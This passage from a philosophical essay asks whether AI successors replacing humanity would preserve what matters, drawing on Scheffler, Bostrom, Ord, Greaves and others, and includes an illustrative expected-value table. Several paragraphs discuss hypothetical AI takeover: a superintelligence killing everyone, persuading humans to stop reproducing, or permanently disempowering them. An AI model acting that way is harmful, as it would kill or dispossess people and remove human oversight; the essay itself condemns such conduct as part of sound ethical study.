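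The doubt is reasonable about a species that appears from nowhere, but AI successors might have lived and worked alongside humans for generations. Scheffler says that the relationships that personalise the future need not be with one's biological descendants. If a dying woman has an AI friend of forty years who will remember her, the future is not a gathering of strangers to her. Scheffler does not discuss such a case, but nothing in his account obviously excludes it.

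Scheffler's argument also depends on when humanity dies out. He accepts that it will eventually, and that this troubles hardly anyone. He says people need it to survive "for a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their own deaths. If humans dwindled voluntarily over several centuries, those alive at the start would have many generations of human successors, and most of their projects would still have a point. The despair would fall on the last few generations. Earlier people could object on their behalf, but that objection would be welfarist, because it concerns how well those later lives go. To have a further objection, they would have to care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

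### Love, interest, valuation and reciprocity

Scheffler thinks people do care in that way. His 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* gives four kinds of reason for caring about those who come later. Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* that he presents these as reasons most people already have, not primarily as moral duties. The four kinds of reason differ in what they require of a successor.

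Reasons of love come from attachment to humanity itself. Scheffler quotes with approval the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who confessed to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to continue. Lawrence Crocker (2021) reports in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* that Bennett wanted there to go on being "animals descended from members of my species", not just creatures that fit some general biological or psychological description. AI successors cannot satisfy that wish, however admirable they are. But Bennett explained the wish by saying that the human story has been exciting and some of its long undertakings are unfinished. AI successors might finish those undertakings, which would satisfy part of what lay behind his preference but not the preference itself.

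One philosopher who develops the idea argues that the humanity people love is a species that has sustained a long history of cultural and personal meanings, and not merely a biological kind. This fits the intuition behind Frick's isolated generations, in which the species carried on but much of what people call humanity was gone. The view still excludes AI successors, because the history is that of a species. They could inherit the meanings, but someone who loves humanity in this sense would still have lost what they loved. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) describes this love as a direct concern for humanity's survival and flourishing, and uses people's reactions to a series of imagined futures to defend a qualified version of the claim that people feel it.

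Reasons of interest depend on someone inheriting human culture, but the inheritors usually don't have to be human. These reasons arise because the value of many activities depends on those who come later, and the third scenario suggests that AI successors could often fill that role. The exceptions are reasons that come from projects serving specifically human needs, such as cancer research, and from loyalty to groups bound by ancestry.

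Reasons of valuation start from the fact that most of what people value would vanish with humanity. Greaves (2019), in her review *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, quotes some of Scheffler's examples, including beautiful singing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Scheffler adds that valuing itself would vanish, and concludes that "the future of humanity is the future of value". That is true only while humans are the only valuers, or at least the only ones capable of valuing such things. If AI successors were valuers too, the future of value would no longer depend on humanity's survival. Human jokes would still need an audience that understands them, but valuing in general could continue with valuers of any kind.

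According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), which also cover Seana Shiffrin's essay *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, she traces the dismay at doomsday mainly to the loss of the practice of acting on reasons and valuing things. Values change anyway, and people can accept this when they change for good reasons. Doomsday is dispiriting because valuable things disappear for no reason or for bad ones. She would find it less troubling if a rational species followed humans and understood what they had valued and why. She is comparing this outcome with doomsday, so her argument does not show that such a species would be as good as human survival. But it suggests that AI successors who rejected some human values after thinking them through might preserve more of what matters to her than successors who copied all of them blindly.

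Reasons of reciprocity rest on mutual dependence. Future people depend on present people for their existence and the state of their world, while present people depend on future people to give much of what they do its point. AI successors and the humans who built them could depend on each other in the same ways. This fourth reason therefore applies to AI successors if the reason of interest does, and Greaves regards it as an add-on to interest.

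So replacement may threaten some of the four reasons and not others, and it matters which is basic. Meijers and Wolters suspect that it is love, because people would not invest so much in projects that outlast them if they did not already care about humanity. If so, replacement threatens the other three reasons too. This seems too strong, since a composer can want listeners in two hundred years without caring whether they are human. Greaves treats love as a special case of valuation, which would make humanity one valued thing among many. She also complains that Scheffler mostly describes how people care, when the question was why they should. A successionist who feels no love for humanity could find no reason of love in the book that applies to them. Scheffler's later *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2025) emphasises how these attachments can motivate people where a sense of duty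 falls short, and a description is more useful for that purpose.

Crocker accepts the four reasons but thinks Scheffler ties them too closely to human generations. Suppose aliens kidnapped the residents of Calgary and raised their descendants in ignorance of earthly culture. The descendants would be human, and others might still love them and wish them well. But nobody would have reasons of interest, valuation or reciprocity to care about them, because they would share no projects with anyone on Earth. Now suppose the last humans are infertile and reaching their seventies when other aliens crash on Earth. These aliens eagerly take up human culture, argue about whether Hamlet was mad and help a man named Bob add to his bottle cap collection. The humans might still regret their extinction, but less than if their culture were dying too.

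Crocker thinks that if AI took the aliens' place, the answer would depend almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible. He says nothing else about AI, but his argument implies that AI successors could satisfy three of Scheffler's reasons if they were conscious and could value things. The reason of love is different because Crocker treats species membership as enough to satisfy it, so that even humans cloned from Egyptian mummies would qualify.

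### AI successors as offspring

A successionist could try to satisfy love as well, by treating AI successors as humanity's offspring. This idea can be tested against Scheffler's 2018 book, in which he explains what makes later people the successors of earlier ones. In a passage that Crocker quotes, Scheffler describes a chain in which every generation brings about the next one "in the familiar way". On this account, humanity's survival requires "human beings who are causally related in familiar ways" to those before and after them. It does not require any particular family line to continue, and Scheffler dismisses a purely biological view of the chain as reductionist.

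AI successors would have a causal link to humans, who made them. The unfamiliarity of this link is a weak objection, since fertilisation outside the body was once unfamiliar too and nobody thinks the resulting children fall outside the chain. A more serious obstacle is that the chain consists of human beings. Danaher argues that this restriction is unnecessary. The infertility scenario shows that people grieve for strangers to whom they have no family tie, so he infers that a similar way of thinking and valuing is what counts, not shared genes. The scenario does show that one's own descendants are not essential, but every missing person in it is human, so it cannot show that the species is inessential.

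"Offspring" can also mean two things. Sutton invites us to celebrate AI systems as offspring because humans made them. Danaher uses the word for artificial beings with a human-like outlook, and says they need no special bond with a parent and no childhood. Scheffler's generations each produce and raise the next, and much of human culture is passed on through that upbringing. AI successors created as finished adults would resemble Crocker's aliens, who might be excellent heirs without being anyone's children. AI successors that grew up among people, learned from particular teachers and later taught others would come much closer to continuing the chain of generations, though they would still not be human.

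Danaher goes further and argues that artificial offspring could be better than biological ones at sustaining the meaning of present lives, because they could survive long journeys between stars and continue human projects after the sun has made the Earth uninhabitable. He offers this partly as a hedge against Mark Johnston's complaint that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation's meaning depends on the next and there must eventually be a last one. But if Scheffler is right that people need only a healthy and indefinitely long human future, the extra time adds little to the meaning of anyone's life now. Danaher also does not recommend replacement, and says that humanity can have artificial offspring alongside biological ones.

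His conditions also create a difficulty for successionists. He insists that artificial offspring should have abilities within or slightly beyond the normal human range, since drastically different beings might stop caring about human projects. The super-beneficiaries in the welfarist case for replacement could be drastically different in how fast they think or what they want. The changes that make AI successors more efficient at producing welfare may therefore make them less suitable as offspring. A successionist who appeals to both advantages has to show that the same beings could have them.

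## What follows for assessing AI extinction risk

Two people can agree that there is a 10% chance of AI ending the human species and still disagree about how bad that would be. Someone who thinks AI successors would carry on most of what matters will expect a smaller loss than someone who thinks nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. A risk estimate therefore has to specify what would be lost as well as how likely the loss is.

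### Definitions that include successors

Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could end "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. He uses "humanity" in this wide sense because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he says that if they ever give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", "humanity" should cover those too.

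In the test case, people gradually stop having children and leave flourishing AI successors behind. The successors are intelligent and come from Earth, so on Bostrom's definition humanity has not ended, and its potential seems intact. Ord would presumably agree if the successors were moral agents. But in the test case they need only be valuers, and a being could care deeply about its own projects without being moved by moral arguments. Ord's definition would not cover such successors, though Bostrom's still would.

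The two definitions also apply differently to hostile AI. Suppose an AI kills everyone and then spends a billion years making steel bolts. Because the AI is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, Earth-originating intelligence has survived, so Bostrom would have to call this a catastrophe on the grounds that the potential for desirable development is gone. Ord could say more simply that humanity is gone.

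Ancestry also matters. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans die out. Such a species would fit Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", but he wrote in 2009 that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The essay therefore refers instead to humanity or its "descendants". AI successors would fit that word better than a newly evolved species would, because humans made them.

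Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humans are special among species now on Earth because they have a high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to support large populations and perhaps settle other planets. She thinks replacement by AI with both features need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The AI might not have to be sentient, since it could create large numbers of other beings with good lives. But she allows that a large enough loss of non-welfarist value could in principle count as an existential catastrophe, so her view does not rule out Frick's argument. Finneron-Burns, who thinks humanity's survival requires human bodies, would classify the test case as the end of humanity.

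### The species and its future

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the disappearance of the species and the destruction of humanity's future potential as different claims. Their October 2026 analysis traces how AI could cause a catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. It distinguishes three outcomes:

- biological extinction, when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains;
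- irreversible collapse, when people permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation;
- permanent disempowerment, when people permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

They count biological extinction as existential only because they assume that humanity's prospects would disappear along with the species. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and change the classification, which they don't do themselves. The change would also affect their category of disempowerment, which they define as a loss of *human* influence. Anyone who counts AI successors as continuing humanity must also decide whether humanity would still control a future run by those successors.

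One way to define continuity is to ask what people are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism, with the view that each of us is a mind. If animalism is true, a non-biological AI cannot be one of us. If we are minds, the answer depends on whether minds like ours need a biological body. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness, but thinks that if they could, some might count as one of us.

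This approach settles what kind of thing AI successors are, but it doesn't show that they continue humanity. A mind in a distant galaxy might be the same kind of thing as a human mind, yet humanity would not survive in it. Handfield suggests a more useful test in *A good exit*. He thinks people benefit when later generations carry on their projects, but would gain nothing if unrelated aliens produced the same achievements far away. The later generations need cultural continuity with earlier ones, but they need not belong to the same species. AI successors could therefore pass this test if they had learned from humans, but would fail it if they threw away everything human. Someone who loves the species itself would still want more than cultural continuity.

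### The killing and the absence

A 2025 analysis of extinction caused by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction into three groups by how they judge each.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. If a superintelligence killed eight billion people, that would be the worst catastrophe possible, but the absence of humans afterwards would not be part of what made it bad. If the superintelligence instead used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humans died out over 120 years, the outcome would be unobjectionable. On these views, the human side of the test case is also unobjectionable, provided the last generations do not suffer.

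On further-loss views, the absence of humans is bad too, and often much worse than the deaths. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only total extinction destroys the whole future. This reasoning would apply in full if AI successors preserved nothing of value. But if they preserved nearly everything that future humans would have achieved and enjoyed, the absence of humans would be a small loss, and the killing would account for most of the badness.

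Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, either because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Most of them still condemn killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group that has called for exterminating everyone. Pro-extinctionists are not necessarily successionists. Someone who thinks conscious life is mostly suffering has reason to oppose conscious AI successors too, and an environmentalist would want to know how much land and energy the successors would use.

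Killing or dispossessing living people is a serious wrong on nearly every view, however valuable their successors would be, just as theft is wrong even if the thief would spend the money better. A strict total utilitarian might say that a good enough future could outweigh the killing, but would still count the deaths as an enormous loss. People can therefore agree on preventing a violent AI takeover without agreeing on the value of AI successors.

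### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 4% chance of final extinction (which leaves no successors), a 6% chance that AI replaces humanity, and a 90% chance that humans survive. Let a future with surviving humans be worth 1 and final extinction 0. The expected value of replacement then depends on *h*, the share of the future's value that requires humans, and *q*, the chance that AI successors preserve the rest.

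If replacement happens, *h* is lost whatever the successors do. The remaining value, 1 − *h*, survives with probability *q*, so the average loss is 1 − (1 − *h*)*q*. Over all three outcomes:

expected loss = 0.04 + 0.06 × (1 − (1 − *h*)*q*)

| *h* | *q* | Loss if replacement happens | Expected loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.079 |
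| 1 | Any | 1 | 0.100 |

The three outcomes have the same probabilities in every row, but the expected loss in the last row is two and a half times that in the first. Anyone who treats a 10% chance of human extinction as a 10% chance of losing everything assumes that *h* is 1 or that *q* is 0.

The choice of numbers also affects whether replacement counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's preferred kind of definition requires an event to remove a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable thresholds. If *h* is 0.3 and *q* is 1, replacement removes about 26% of that expected value, below both thresholds. If *q* falls to 0.5, replacement removes about 62%, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. These percentages are slightly smaller than the losses in the table because the expected value already allows for the chance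 of disaster.

Several things could make *q* low. The successors might not be conscious, in which case their own lives would contain no joy, though Greaves's point about non-sentient creators means *q* need not be zero. They might be conscious but care about nothing worthwhile, like the easily satisfied minds that want only a certain number of stars to exist. They might also break down soon after the last humans die.

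How the successors came to power is also evidence about the kind of future they would build. An AI that killed its makers has shown that strong moral reasons do not stop it, so it is less likely to build a good future than an AI to which people willingly handed over the world. This evidence is not conclusive, since human societies founded by conquest have later produced great art and abolished slavery. The test case stipulates that *q* is 1, but nobody assessing a real AI system could do that.

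The formula covers only the value of the future, so the wrong of killing people has to be counted separately. It also assigns the same value to every future in which humans survive, including those in which they are permanently disempowered.

A more serious limit is that the calculation assumes the successors can at best match humans. If their future were worth 3 instead of 1, replacement would contribute 0.06 × (1 − 3), or −0.12, and the expected loss of 0.04 would become an expected gain of 0.08. A total utilitarian who believes in super-beneficiaries might accept such figures. If the successors suffered terribly, their future could be worse than no future at all, and the loss from replacement would be greater than 1.

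The number *h* also quantifies what Frick and Scheffler describe as reasons to preserve something. Suppose new technology made the successors' future a thousand times more valuable. The human share of the possible value would then shrink almost to nothing. But the reason someone who cherishes humanity has to preserve it would not shrink with that share, just as a man's reason to keep his late wife's letters does not weaken when his house rises in price. A small *h* may therefore reflect the size of the alternative rather than a weak reason to preserve humanity.

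### Reasons for us and reasons for an impartial judge

The value of *h* may also depend on who is judging. Scheffler's four reasons apply to people who are attached to humanity or whose projects depend on its future. A judge who favours neither humans nor AI might not share them.

Handfield uses a simple model to explain the difference. The well-being of generation *i* in a history of *n* generations is *w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*), where *p*ᵢ stands for goods the generation produces and enjoys by itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for goods it gets from later generations continuing its projects. An extra generation usually increases these shared goods, so people have a strong reason to want others to follow them. But some generation has to be the last, so postponing extinction only moves the misfortune to different people.

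He calls these reasons partial because they have special force for the people whose projects are at stake. He grants that they also have some impartial weight, since anyone minimally benevolent would want other people's projects to succeed. But in a replacement, the last few generations' loss would be tiny compared with a future lasting millions of years, and smaller still if the AI successors continued human culture. An impartial judge who accepted only reasons of this kind would therefore set *h* close to zero, even though the last humans might reasonably think they were losing most of what they cared about.

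Frick's argument seems to offer more, because if something has final value, everyone should have a reason to preserve it. Handfield doubts that it is good in itself for a species to last longer. He compares a crowded population that dies out quickly with a much smaller one that lasts far longer, where each life in one is paired with an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history, though he admits that it is hard to argue about such values without begging the question. Someone who shares Frick's view would probably prefer the longer history, so the example is unlikely to change many minds.

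People make most risk assessments on behalf of other people. Sauchelli argues, against Finneron-Burns, that kinship with other humans needs a strong justification before it can properly guide decisions such as policy choices. That demand seems too strict for a government, which can protect a monument because its citizens love it without first proving that everyone should. But this justification would disappear if the citizens stopped caring, and it would not show AI successors that they had a reason to care about humanity.

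### What to prioritise

People who think *h* is close to 1 should try to prevent any human extinction. Finneron-Burns concludes that efforts to reduce existential risk should focus on preserving human beings, their abilities and their flourishing. In her view, creating good AI successors would not make up for the loss of humanity. A steady, voluntary decline towards zero population would also be a serious concern, although on equivalence views there would be nothing wrong with it.

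If *h* is close to 0, the priority is to prevent extinction without worthwhile successors. Research into whether AI systems are conscious, and into what they care about, then becomes much more important. With *h* at 0 and *q* at 0.5, raising *q* to 0.6 would reduce the expected loss by 0.006, as much as cutting the chance of final extinction from 4% to 3.4% and raising the chance of human survival by the same amount. Finneron-Burns points out that, since humans will almost certainly die out eventually, people who care only about intelligence, culture and flourishing might do better to create conscious superintelligence before then than to delay human extinction. Even so, it would be wrong to pursue that goal by killing or dispossessing people.

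People who give *h* a middling value, or who are unsure about either number, have most reason to keep humans and digital minds together, as Shulman and Bostrom recommend. Coexistence would preserve whatever requires humans while allowing digital minds to add value of their own. It would also give people time to learn what these minds are like before making an irreversible choice. Humans could still decide later to have fewer children, but if they died out they would be hard to bring back, and their history would have been broken. Survival on a small share of the resources would not be enough, however. Humans would also need a lasting say in how the shared world is run, because Sienicki and Sienicki would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if humans survived.
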